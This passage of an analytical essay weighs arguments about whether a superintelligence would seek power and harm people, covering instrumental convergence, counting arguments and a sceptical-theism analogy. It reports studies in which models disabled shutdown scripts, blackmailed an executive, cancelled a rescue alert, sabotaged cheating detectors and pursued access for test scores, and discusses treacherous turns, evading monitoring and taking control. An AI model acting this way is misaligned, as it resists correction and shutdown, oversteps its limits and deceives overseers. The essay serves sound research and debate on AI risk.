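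He then proved that no ranking of this sort can cover every choice. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two branches. On the first, it can rule out any one outcome, and the other three are then equally likely. On the second, it can pick a favourite, which then has a probability of 1/2, while the others have 1/6 each. An easily pleased agent might give a utility of 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth. It would prefer the first branch, where ruling out the bad outcome makes a good one certain, to the second, where the chance of a good one is 5/6. A hard-to-please agent might give 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest. It would prefer the second branch, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 rather than 1/3.

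Our ignorance could be perfectly symmetric in both cases, with no idea which outcome the agent singles out. We could still be almost sure that it would choose the first branch, or almost sure that it would choose the second, depending on whether we expected it to be easy or hard to please. If the four utilities are instead independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the agent is equally likely to choose either branch. Knowing which branch gives "more power" therefore doesn't let us predict the choice.

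The gap in the ranking matters less as the available power approaches the maximum. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser prefers anything to it, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, since small changes in what the agent can do make only small changes in expected utility. So he thinks convergence lets us predict a good deal about an AI with a real chance of gaining near-absolute power, unless it already expects very good results without it or would lose a lot by trying. Convergence lets us predict much less about an AI in a crowded world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for near-absolute power and pursuing power is risky.

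One agent can also have power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings and would all give way to anyone who suggested something else, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Gaining power means taking it from others mainly when people want different things and won't give way. Whether a superintelligence's gain in power would reduce ours depends on how far its aims differ from ours.

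### Why survival drops out of Gallow's list

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks a similar question and finds much less convergence than Bostrom had claimed. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and draws her desires at random. Unlike Tarsney, he lets her care about how a result comes about, so she might want to compute the digits of pi but prefer not to interrupt her calculations to repurpose anyone's atoms. On this view, no option simply contains another, because doing nothing while alive and being dead are different outcomes, and she could prefer either. Gallow proves that in any single choice between two acts, Sia's random desires are as likely to favour one as the other.

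With three or more acts to choose from, Sia leans slightly toward those that leave less to chance. The expected utility of a gamble is an average over many possible results, so it tends to fall in the middle of the range and is less likely to be the highest. In an example with three acts, Gallow finds that her probabilities of choosing each are about 38%, 33% and 29%. He doubts that this makes Sia any more likely to gather resources or improve her own mind, since the results of doing so are hard to predict.

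Gallow finds that Sia tends to keep her desires when one choice leads to another. Suppose she will later choose between *a* and *b*, and could now adopt new desires that would make her choose *a*. There are three possible results: she changes her desires and gets *a*, keeps them and gets *a*, or keeps them and gets *b*. If her utilities for these results are independent and come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires with a probability of 2/3, because doing so lets her choose between two of the three. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

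Gallow also finds that Sia tends to keep her options open. If someone offers her a different prize each day and the game ends when she takes one, she will probably turn down the first prize, because it is unlikely to be the one she likes best.

A bias toward keeping options open can lead an agent to risk its life, as a case from Gallow shows. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again, for up to ten rounds. Suppose she picks one complete plan at random and sticks to it. Ten of the 11 possible plans start with pulling the trigger, so she would probably risk her life.

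The example shows that survival isn't favoured for its own sake, but I don't think it weakens the usual forecast much. Sia plays roulette because the safe option leaves her no further choices. Outside such games, an agent normally has more choices if it survives than if it dies, so under Gallow's model she would usually lean toward surviving.

His point about the drawbacks of seeking power is more serious. Being a billionaire would help him reach many of his ends, but he won't try to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Similarly, an AI that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources, since this would delay the milk. People sometimes reply that the drawbacks would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is whatever the agent wants to avoid, so calling the drawbacks small assumes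 something about its desires. He is right about some drawbacks, such as being interrupted when the agent dislikes it. But the probability of failure depends mainly on the agent's abilities and its opponents, and we may know something about those.

### One outcome against three

The following example, which neither Tarsney nor Gallow works through, shows how much the chance of failure matters. An agent can choose option A, which leads to one fixed outcome, or option B, which represents having power and lets it pick any one of three others. Its utilities for the four outcomes are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The agent chooses B unless A's outcome is its favourite of the four, so it chooses B with probability 3/4.

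Now suppose that B works only with probability *p*, and that failure is worth 0. If the best of the three outcomes has utility *M*, then B is worth *pM*, and the agent chooses B when *pM* is greater than the utility of A. The utility of A is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the probability that it falls below *pM* is *pM*. On average *M* is 3/4, so the probability of choosing B is 0.75*p*, which is above one half only if *p* is above 2/3. At a 40% chance of success, the agent would choose B only 30% of the time. Even with an unlimited number of outcomes to pick from, *p* would have to be above 1/2 for the agent to be more likely to choose B than A.

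These thresholds assume that high and low utilities are equally common. To see what happens otherwise, one can make the agent harder to please by raising each random utility to the fourth power, which pushes most of them toward 0, or easier to please by taking fourth roots:

| Kind of agent | Average utility of an outcome | Chance of success above which B is more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 0.8 | 90% |
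| Evenly spread | 0.5 | 67% |
| Hard to please | 0.2 | 20% |

In all three rows, we are equally ignorant about which outcome the agent likes best. The rows differ only in how much of what it wants the agent could expect to get without taking a risk. An AI that wants as much as possible of something, such as paperclips, belongs near the bottom of the table, because what people let it have would be tiny compared with what it could make using the whole planet. An AI that wants to finish a piece of work and do it well belongs near the top.

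The consequences of failure matter as much as its probability. Suppose an agent that tries B and fails ends up with A. Then it loses nothing by trying, and it chooses B with probability 3/4 however small *p* is. An AI that could look for security holes without anyone noticing would be in roughly this position. Close monitoring would put it in the case where failure is worth 0.

An agent that already has a lot of freedom also has less reason to gamble. If it could choose among three outcomes without risk, and among nine others by seizing power, the probability that it tries is 0.75*p*³, where *p* is its chance of success. It is more likely than not to try only if *p* is above about 87%. The terms people offer an AI could therefore change its choice without changing its goals.

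### From a useful thing to a catastrophe

Thorstad thinks that defenders of convergence tend to conflate three claims of very different strength. The claim he calls goal realization is that, for many goals and situations, certain things such as money would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goals. Goal pursuit is the claim that many intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic goal pursuit is the claim that many would pursue them to such an extent that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. The argument for disaster depends on catastrophic goal pursuit, but most of the evidence people offer for it supports only goal realization.

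Thorstad gives the example of robbing a bank. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Most people like to be paid, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. He thinks this is partly because they would fail, but also because most people find the idea unappealing.

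Defenders will answer that Thorstad knows he has scruples, whereas the argument is about an agent whose values we don't know. Tarsney considers an agent that intrinsically dislikes seeking power, and remarks that if we know nothing about an agent's values, we have no more reason to expect this dislike than a liking for power. This reply works against anyone who assumes that an AI would be like a decent human. But because the reply depends on our ignorance, any evidence that training gives an AI scruples would weaken the forecast that it would seek power, and Thorstad thinks there is such evidence.

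They can also point out that scruples have to be strong enough to outweigh what the AI would gain by ignoring them. Suppose an AI expects to achieve 10 units of its goal if it respects people's wishes and 100 if it takes control, and its dislike of overriding people is worth 50 units. It will take control, since 100 minus 50 is still more than 10. The scruple would stop it only if it were worth more than 90. A superintelligence might gain nearly everything by taking control, far more than a robber could get from a bank, so a scruple that easily prevents a robbery might not be enough.

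A further reply is that a single agent that sought power and succeeded would be enough to cause a catastrophe. If people built 100 systems capable of taking over, and each had an independent 1% chance of trying, the chance that at least one would try is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The independence is doubtful, though, because developers train similar systems in similar ways. Other systems might also help to stop one that tried.

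Clark argues that if people might stop an agent's project, the agent expects to achieve less, whatever the project is. This avoids guessing how goals are distributed. With a 10% chance that someone halts a project worth 100 units, the agent expects 90 and should be willing to give up as many as 10 to remove the threat. The argument applies to agents that regard their goals as settled and expect nothing useful from human correction. An agent that wasn't sure it had understood its goal might want people to be able to stop it, because they would tend to do so when it was wrong.

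Clark concedes that this argument gives the direction of an incentive but not its size, so it doesn't predict what the agent will do. The agent might reduce the threat by obeying, by making itself indispensable, by influencing the few people who could switch it off, or by getting rid of them, whichever was easiest. The argument therefore doesn't undermine Thorstad's distinction. It does suggest that catastrophic pursuit of power might look mild for a long time, since an agent that made itself indispensable would be serving people well while they lost the practical ability to overrule it.

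Nate Sharadin raises a more basic doubt in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Bostrom's argument depends on what it means to "promote" a goal, and Sharadin argues that neither of the two main kinds of account in philosophy supports a dangerous form of convergence. On one kind of account, you promote a goal by making it more probable. That account seems good enough for predicting a calculating agent, which will compare probabilities whether or not philosophers have settled what promotion is.

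### Tests on present models

Researchers have begun to look for this behaviour in trained models. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risky AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer partway through. Some models disabled the script and carried on. In one version, OpenAI's o3 did this in 79 runs out of 100. When also instructed to allow the shutdown, it still disabled the script in seven. In later tests on more models, the rate of sabotage reached 97% in some cases.

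Two researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the experiment and concluded that the models were unsure whether the instruction to finish the problems or the one about shutting down took priority. When they stated that shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering. Palisade then tried clearer instructions and found that most models complied far more often, but some still interfered. The results are good evidence that a model may treat shutdown as one more obstacle to finishing a task, but weak evidence that it wants to survive, because training that rewards models for getting round obstacles would explain most of what happened.

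Also in 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in a fictional firm. Each model handled the firm's email and discovered that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. Critics objected that Anthropic had closed off the easy alternatives and left the blackmail material in plain view, so the models may have been playing out an obvious story. Claude Opus 4's written reasoning is evidence against that explanation, because the model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it stated that it was being tested. Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in actual use.

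The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The attack on Hugging Face was not staged, and many of the agents collected access as a means to a test score, much as Omohundro's chess robot would collect computers. But they showed no interest in the access beyond that score. Sonnet 4's erratic answers about being disconnected are also evidence against a stable wish to stay on. Clark, who thinks the incentive is real, calls it an open question whether today's leading models internally represent shutdown as undesirable.

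In these tests, models pursued access and continued operation for the length of a task, which is small-scale goal pursuit in Thorstad's sense. None of the models had a realistic chance of near-absolute power, so the tests couldn't show what a model would do with such a chance. They also don't show that models reliably refrain from seeking power when it would help with a task, so they don't support relying on the models' scruples.

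I would put the probability that a superintelligence tries to take control from people at about 80% if its goals last for years, it wants as much as possible of something, and it has a very good chance of success. Most of the remaining 20% is the chance that training gave it an aversion to power strong enough to hold. If its goals end with each project, or it expects to fail and suffer badly for it, I would put the probability below 20%. The chance of success affects whether it would try, so a person who raises their estimate that a superintelligence would win a conflict should also raise their estimate that it would start one.

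## Judging whether its aims would be harmful to people

A superintelligence that took control of the world might use it well, so predicting that people would suffer requires some view of what it would want. It could do great harm without malice, though many people dismiss the prediction because they can't see why a machine would hate us. The case for catastrophe requires only indifference or competition. An indifferent superintelligence might harm people as a side effect of something else, as a builder who drains a marsh kills the frogs. One that competed with people might take their land or energy, or remove them because they could interfere with its plans. Collier explains in *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that they expect a superintelligence to be alien rather than malicious.

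People can live only in a narrow range of conditions, so an AI with no interest in them could kill them just by building a lot. Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, while human energy use is about 20 terawatts. If an AI's factories released as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, the average temperature would rise by roughly 50°C. That would take a 6,000-fold increase in energy use, or fewer than 13 doublings. The AI could avoid the problem by putting its factories in space, and it might want to because computers also work badly in the heat, but whether it would do so to protect people depends on its aims.

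### From possible to likely

The orthogonality thesis shows only that harmful aims are possible. People who think such aims are likely often rely on a counting argument. The online essay *Counting arguments in AI safety* sets out the usual version, in which a superintelligence could have any of a vast number of goals, only a tiny share of which are compatible with our survival. On this argument, unless training strongly favours that share, the AI will probably end up with a goal that leads to our deaths.

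The essay objects that a "share" of the possible goals has no meaning until someone decides how to measure them. The principle of indifference had the same problem in the cube factory example, where the answer depended on whether one measured the cubes by side length or volume.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the argument to one that creationists use. They calculate that hardly any possible arrangements of amino acids make a working protein, and conclude that working proteins could not have arisen by chance. The calculation doesn't refute evolution, because natural selection doesn't draw whole proteins at random.

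A commenter under *Counting arguments in AI safety* replied that although no measure of the possible goals is uniquely correct, friendly goals make up a tiny share of them on almost any measure that doesn't build in something specific about people. The author answered that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet clever animals with legs evolved without much difficulty. Nobody knows whether it is similarly easy to train an AI that doesn't want to kill us.

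The commenter seems right about minds drawn at random, but nobody plans to build an AI that way. The same commenter supposed, purely for illustration, that one random superintelligence in 10^9999 would be friendly, but that training on human writing might raise the probability to around 20%, and further training to perhaps 50%. Singling out one mind in 10^9999 takes about 33,000 yes-or-no facts, which would fit in less than two pages of text, whereas developers train their models on trillions of words. Training therefore provides more than enough information to pick out a friendly goal. This helps only if the information is about the AI's aims, and not just about behaviour that many different aims would produce.

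### What training selects

In 2024, the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope gave an example of how wrong predictions about training can be when they are based on counting possible outcomes. Neural networks trained on 992 worked examples of adding four-digit numbers learn to add. There are 100 million such problems, and a network that has learned the 992 answers could in principle answer the others in any way. Only one way gets them all right, while the number of ways to get some wrong has about 430 million digits. Someone counting these ways would predict that practically every network memorises its examples and fails on new problems.

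Belrose and Pope describe an experiment showing that networks can fit their training data and still fail on new cases. Researchers deliberately trained networks to be nearly perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Some of these were very similar to the network that ordinary training found, which got 98.5% of new examples right. Training evidently favours patterns that carry over to new cases, for reasons unrelated to how many networks of each kind are possible.

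Belrose and Pope argue against a counting argument for expecting a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong enough. According to the counting argument, an AI with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to behave well in training, so that it could keep the goal and pursue it later. Far more goals are therefore compatible with pretending to be good than with being good, so training will probably produce an AI that pretends. Belrose and Pope think the probability that such an AI would arise spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

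Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whose report on the subject they had criticised, replied with an example. Bob went to a restaurant in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If you know nothing else about him, you should think he probably ate Chinese food. Now suppose you learn that he also went out last week, and chose one of the town's 100 golf courses over its 1,000 cinemas. Counting venues would have misled you about his hobbies, but his choice of golf tells you very little about his taste in food. Similarly, the addition example shows that training favours networks that can add, but we would need separate evidence about which aims it favours.

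Carlsmith is right that success at addition doesn't justify a figure as low as 0.1%. A new addition problem closely resembles the ones in training, whereas developers can't safely give a superintelligence real chances to seize control during its training and see what it does. However, his example shows that counting establishes little, since one good piece of evidence about Bob's tastes would outweigh the number of restaurants.

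Some trained systems have ended up with the wrong aims. Thorstad describes one that learned to open chests with keys and came to pursue the keys themselves, so when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Another was rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes, and learned to put a bucket over its head. The first system learned the wrong goal from a reasonable reward, while the second system's designers rewarded the wrong thing.

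Thorstad thinks we can learn little about advanced AI from these failures because the systems were so simple. He tested a modern language model on an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Asked whether it would do this, GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understands what people would object to. But a system can understand this and still do harm, so the answer is only weak evidence about how a much more capable system would act if it could get away with more. It is still some evidence, because developers train these models to act on such reasons as well as to state them.

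### How far off the aims would have to be

Misalignment comes in degrees. Thorstad points out that a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would expect it to end civilisation. To cause a disaster, an AI would have to care far too little about people losing control of their future, or so much about something else that the amount it could realistically get would outweigh that loss.

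A small error in an AI's aims can still be dangerous if nothing limits how many points it can add. Suppose an AI counts humanity's loss of control as minus a million points and wrongly gives itself one point for each cup of green tea that people drink. If every cup counts equally, the AI would gain by taking over if that led to more than a million extra cups, and people already drink far more than that every day. If the points from tea level off at 1,000, the tea could never outweigh the loss of control. An AI with a slight error and no limit could therefore be more dangerous than one with a large error whose points soon level off.

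Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that alignment is a single scale. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they write that an AI that behaves nicely 95% of the time isn't therefore 95% nice. They imagine a superintelligence with every human value except a liking for novelty. It would find the best possible day and repeat it forever. They don't think this would happen, because engineers skilled enough to get everything else right could almost surely stop the AI from rushing ahead before they had finished.

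The example also assumes that people can't correct the AI afterwards. If they can, they would soon notice that it doesn't value novelty and fix that. How bad an error is therefore depends on whether the AI still accepts correction, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think that getting this trait right matters much more than listing all our values correctly.

### Strange aims and fatal ones

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the errors to be large. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that developers grow AIs rather than craft them, a bit like growing an organism, and that the results do things nobody asked for. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Natural selection gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provided energy, but once people had the technology, they invented sweeteners with no calories. Someone who knew only what evolution was selecting for would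 not have predicted this. The two think training will likewise give an AI drives that suit its training, but that these drives will lead to unforeseeable behaviour once the AI has more options.

They are nevertheless confident that the result would be fatal. In a passage that Collier quotes, they say that a future full of flourishing people isn't the most efficient way to satisfy strange alien purposes, so an AI wouldn't happen to create one, any more than we would happen to keep a prime number of stones in our homes. As with the lottery, there is no contradiction in this. But the comparison assumes that the AI's aims would have no connection with people, and critics of the counting argument reject that assumption.

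Collier doubts it because the most capable AIs learn from human writing, and their misbehaviour so far has been easy to understand. Chatbots flatter people because flattery keeps people using the product. "Sydney", a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage, behaved like a jealous girlfriend. Collier also notes that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to write an AI by hand. This suggests that the way companies now grow AIs isn't what convinced Yudkowsky, though he could answer that both methods happen to be dangerous.

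*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, another reply to the book, argues that the book's thesis rests on the analogy with evolution and can't be tested. Evolution selected animals only for having descendants, not for wanting them, whereas developers can test what a model does in many situations and retrain it. The analogy shows that selecting for a result need not produce an agent that wants it, but it is a poor guide to how often this mismatch will occur.

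Transformer's *Book Review* grants that an AI's preferences would be weird but finds no good explanation of why they would lead to extermination. The reviewer asks why humans keep monkeys around. A commenter replied that more than half of primate species are in danger of extinction as a side effect of human activity, because people have valued timber and farmland more than monkeys. Similarly, Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car, and that the rest remain because some people enjoy having them. These examples suggest that a powerful species can badly harm others without intending to, and that affection from even some of its members can save a few.

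In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that an AI with alien motivations might still be safe if it turned down opportunities to take control from people. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that this could work, but he shares their alarm at having to rely on it and thinks people should stop doing so as quickly as possible.

### Unforeseen ways to leave people alone

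The critic's strongest argument is that if a superintelligence would have options nobody can imagine, these might include ways to get what it wants without harming anyone, as well as new weapons. People might one day have the technology to kill every jellyfish in the sea, but the same technology would probably make jellyfish easier to avoid, and most people would rather avoid them. The researcher Katja Grace has suggested that humans don't trade with ants mainly because they can't talk to them. A superintelligence could talk to us, and might find uses for us that we haven't thought of.

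This argument shows that an AI's ability to kill everyone doesn't mean that it would. But it doesn't make harm and harmlessness equally likely, because a harmless option has to be better by the AI's own standards, not just available. If the AI wants as much as possible of something, then however well it uses everything else, it can get more by using the Earth too. New inventions would increase what it could do with the Earth as well as without it. The argument works much better for an AI that wants to finish a particular project. The more capable such an AI is, the more easily it can get everything it wants while leaving people alone.

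A superintelligence might also have unforeseen reasons to spare people, such as worry about how other powerful agents would treat an AI that had destroyed its makers. But it might equally have unforeseen reasons to get rid of people. Someone with no idea which kind of reason is more likely should let the two roughly cancel out, so they can't argue that the risk is small by citing only the possible reasons to spare people.

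The Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that could use the rest would lose almost nothing by sparing people and leaving us our share. It would lose more at the start, when all its factories would be on Earth and leaving people alone might delay everything else. Even so, a very slight preference for keeping people alive might be enough for it to spare us.

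### Whether a little concern would be enough

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, made this case in an online exchange with Soares. He was discussing tiny amounts of kindness, enough for an AI to make a trivial effort for a weaker species but not big sacrifices. He thinks humans, the only highly intelligent species we have seen, have this much kindness, because they collectively spend far more than a millionth of their resources protecting what weaker creatures want. Christiano therefore thought it strange to be 90% confident, as he took Yudkowsky and Soares to be, that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources to such creatures.

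In Christiano's summary, Yudkowsky argues that human kindness came from a long list of accidents. Our ancestors needed to trade favours, lived among allies, and used empathy to understand one another. He thinks aliens would be unlikely to have had the same accidents, and AIs almost certain not to. Christiano replied that a long list makes kindness look less rare. If ten separate influences each made humans a little kinder, other minds probably have some influences of their own that do the same. Developers train AIs to imitate people, who are often kind, and reward them for treating people well.

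Christiano at first found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human motives before people became clever, but developers will keep training AIs as the AIs get smarter, and this could remove kindness wherever it lowers their scores. He concluded that this would happen only if kindness were a handicap in training.

Soares granted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying existing people's preferences in precisely the right way, they would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he doubted that it would do so in the right way. He also doubted that humans have the kind of kindness Christiano described. If we met a young alien civilisation, he thought, we would probably teach it the meaning of friendship rather than grant its wishes. If Anyone Builds It makes the point with several things an AI might do if it wanted to give free people what they want:

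| What the AI might do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Grant any wish that anyone makes | Somebody wishes for humanity's destruction |
| Separate people and give each a limited supply of wishes | All but the most careful ruin their minds or lives |
| Satisfy every apparent preference, including cruel ones | The world fills with spite and revenge |
| Hold people to the values of the 2020s | They can't change as they become wiser |
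| Count nearly all living things equally as people | It builds a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals |

Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. Some seem unlikely for an AI that learned from human writing, because it would know that people would hate the result, and respecting what people want presumably rules out doing things they would hate. In other rows people survive, though in a world that few would choose. Yudkowsky and Soares have a better argument about how the AI's preferences would interact. An AI that liked having humans around might like a modified version of them even more, just as people who care about nature would gladly change mosquitoes so that they no longer killed children.

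A little concern also gives people little protection when they are a threat. Soares points out that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and the first might find it easier to kill them than to guard against this. Suppose leaving people free gave the AI a one-in-10,000 chance of losing everything. Its expected loss would be 100 times what it would give up for people if it cared enough to spend a millionth of its resources on them. But the AI could take away people's advanced computers and watch them closely, which would probably take few resources once it was in control. Slight kindness therefore makes extinction less likely without making it likely that people would stay free.

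Christiano and Soares disagree less than this exchange might suggest. Christiano puts the probability that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, largely because of rapid industrialisation and conflict. Soares said he was unsure whether he would go above 90% for his side. A 50% chance already makes a takeover extremely dangerous, and Christiano objects to claims of near-certain death partly because they make the people warning about AI look unreasonable.

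### Whether it would revise its aims

A clever enough agent might notice that its aims were bad and change them. In a 2022 paper, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon used a version of this idea to argue that the standard case for existential risk from AI is invalid, because they think its proponents use "intelligence" in two senses. When proponents predict that an AI will outthink humanity, they mean general intelligence, the broad ability that people have, which includes thinking about which goals are worth pursuing. When they defend the orthogonality thesis, they mean instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal. An AI with general intelligence could question a goal like making paperclips. An AI with only instrumental intelligence could not, but Müller and Cannon see no reason to expect such an AI to surpass us in the way the argument requires.

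A superintelligence could think about its goals and still keep them. Many people know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, yet they use contraception without feeling that they have made a mistake. When people give up a goal, it is usually because it conflicts with something else they care about. An AI that cared about nothing related to people would have no such reason to change in our favour.

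The argument would be much stronger if there were moral truths that any sufficiently rational agent would recognise and act on. Philosophers disagree about whether such truths exist, so it would be unreasonable to rule them out or to rely on them. Reflection is more promising for an AI trained on human writing than for a mind drawn at random, since the AI might start with many human standards for judging its aims.

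Reflection could also make good aims worse. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly expect that even if a young AI robustly wanted to do what people mean, it would lose that wish once it began to reflect and modify itself. A critic who says nobody can foresee a superintelligence's conclusions can't assume they would favour us, and Yudkowsky and Soares have the same difficulty in assuming they wouldn't. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that a purely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

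### What current models show

In early 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding examples. In each example, a user asked for ordinary code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the model about unrelated subjects. On eight questions they had selected, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AIs should enslave humans. On a broader set chosen in advance, it did so about 6% of the time. They called this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

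Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as very surprising, so even people who knew exactly what the training involved would probably not have predicted its effect on the model's apparent aims. This should lower our confidence in predictions of a superintelligence's aims based on its training, and it applies equally to predictions that those aims will be safe.

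The result also counts against the idea that an AI's aims will be incomprehensibly strange. The model began to talk like a villain, a common character in human writing. One explanation is that a malicious person would write code that secretly harms the user, so training on such code made the model imitate a malicious person more generally. If so, training gives a model one of many broadly human characters, and a small mistake can give it a very bad one. An AI could then be malicious, a possibility that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not depend on.

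Later experiments fit this explanation. In June 2025, OpenAI researchers found a pattern of activity inside such models associated with toxic characters, and could remove the misaligned behaviour with about 120 examples of good conduct. In November, Anthropic researchers reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also sabotaged code meant to detect cheating, in 12% of attempts. When they told a model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misconduct disappeared. The model's broader behaviour seems to have depended on what the cheating implied about its character. Nobody had foreseen the original effect, but once researchers had a theory of it, they could predict some of what would reduce it.

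Anthropic's 2025 tests of agentic misalignment, in which models blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them, are more relevant to competition. In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and most of the models were willing to cancel the alert that would bring help, though Anthropic called the set-up extremely contrived. An explicit instruction not to endanger people reduced such behaviour but didn't eliminate it. Harming the executive was a way to avoid replacement or to protect a goal that the researchers had assigned. In that situation, one can roughly predict harmful conduct from the assigned goal and the obstacle, without guessing at any strange aim.

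The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed indifference outside a staged test, harming a company while trying to understand a scorer. None of these cases shows a settled aim of harming people, and most of the models behaved well most of the time in ordinary use. That good behaviour is some evidence about their aims, but it is weaker evidence about the aims of a superintelligence, which would have options that no one has tested.

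If a superintelligence had lasting aims of its own, present evidence seems compatible with anything from a 20% to a 70% chance that those aims would be very bad for people if it were in control. Learning that it had taken control against people's wishes should raise the estimate, because an AI that cared about those wishes would be less likely to do so. Someone who starts at 45%, and thinks AIs with harmful aims are five times as likely to seize control as AIs with benign ones, should move to about 80%. That figure includes futures in which people survive with little say over their lives. The probability that most people would die is lower, perhaps around Christiano's 50%, because keeping people alive could take so little of a superintelligence's resources.

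## Checking that ignorance is applied evenly

Today's AI models behave well most of the time, and anyone who expects a superintelligence to be harmful has to explain why this isn't more reassuring. The usual explanation is that a clever AI with bad aims would also behave well while it needed people's trust. Critics find this doubt suspiciously convenient, because it is used to dismiss the evidence against the warning but not to question the warning itself. Philosophers of religion have argued for decades about a very similar doubt.

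### Reasons beyond our understanding

If a perfectly good God knows everything and can do anything, it is hard to see why there is so much suffering. In 1979 the philosopher William Rowe gave the example of a fawn that burns to death in a forest fire with nobody there. A good God would allow this only if some greater good required it. Rowe argued that since we can't think of any such good, there probably isn't one, and so there probably isn't a God.

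Sceptical theists reject the step from "we can't think of a reason" to "there probably is no reason". Stephen Wykstra, who revived this answer in 1984, called the step a "noseeum" inference, after a biting insect that is usually too small to see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* illustrates the mistake with a doctor who drops a needle, looks it over and announces that it is free of germs. The needle would have looked the same with germs on it, so looking gave the doctor no reason to think it was clean. Sceptical theists think we are in the same position with the fawn, because if God had a reason, we probably couldn't work it out, just as a baby can't evaluate its parents' plans.

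The encyclopedia also compares us to a novice watching a grandmaster, who knows that the grandmaster wants to win but can't see how a particular move helps. Yudkowsky's side uses chess in much the same way. But believers infer that God's aims are good from their definition of God, whereas the definition of a superintelligence doesn't specify its aims.

### Keeping the doubt in one place

It is hard to say that God's reasons are beyond us and then make claims about what God would do. Lovering (2009), in *On what god would do*, argues that if we can never know what God would do, believers lose every argument for God's existence, because each depends on some claim about what God would do. For example, the argument that God explains why the universe suits intelligent life assumes that a good God would want intelligent beings to exist. If we can always know, believers lose their answer to Rowe.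 So they have to say that we can know in some cases and not in others, and Lovering asks for a "principled distinction" between the two.

He tries to supply one himself by suggesting that we are ignorant only when the answer depends on what is good all things considered. But whether God would create a universe with intelligent life depends on that too, so the distinction would rule out the argument that believers wanted to keep. A reviewer summed up the difficulty as "Ignorance is difficult to contain" in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece on a later book by Lovering.

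Wielenberg's *Sceptical theism and divine lies* (2010) applies the same charge to God's word. Many people believe in an afterlife only because they think God has told them about it. If God could have an unimaginable reason for letting a fawn burn, God could also have one for lying to us. *Sceptical theism and divine truths* (2011) replies that this argument is less plausible than the sceptical theists' own argument against Rowe. Justin McBrayer and Philip Swenson answer that, other things being equal, God would tell the truth, and that sceptical theism rules out only judgements about what God would do all things considered.

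In his 2013 draft *Wielenberg's Divine Lies, and McBrayer and Swenson's response*, the philosopher Stephen Law called this kind of selective doubt "inconsistent and partisan". McBrayer and Swenson's reply also proves too much, because God would, other things being equal, save the fawn as well.

Wielenberg (2025), in *Opaque Theism and Divine Testimony*, now attributes the problem to the amount of inexplicable evil in the world, together with what he regards as the Christian God's record of deceiving people about future events, rather than to sceptical theism itself. A similar change would improve many arguments about AI, because a record of deception is a much better reason to distrust an agent than the general observation that its mind is beyond ours.

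### The treacherous turn

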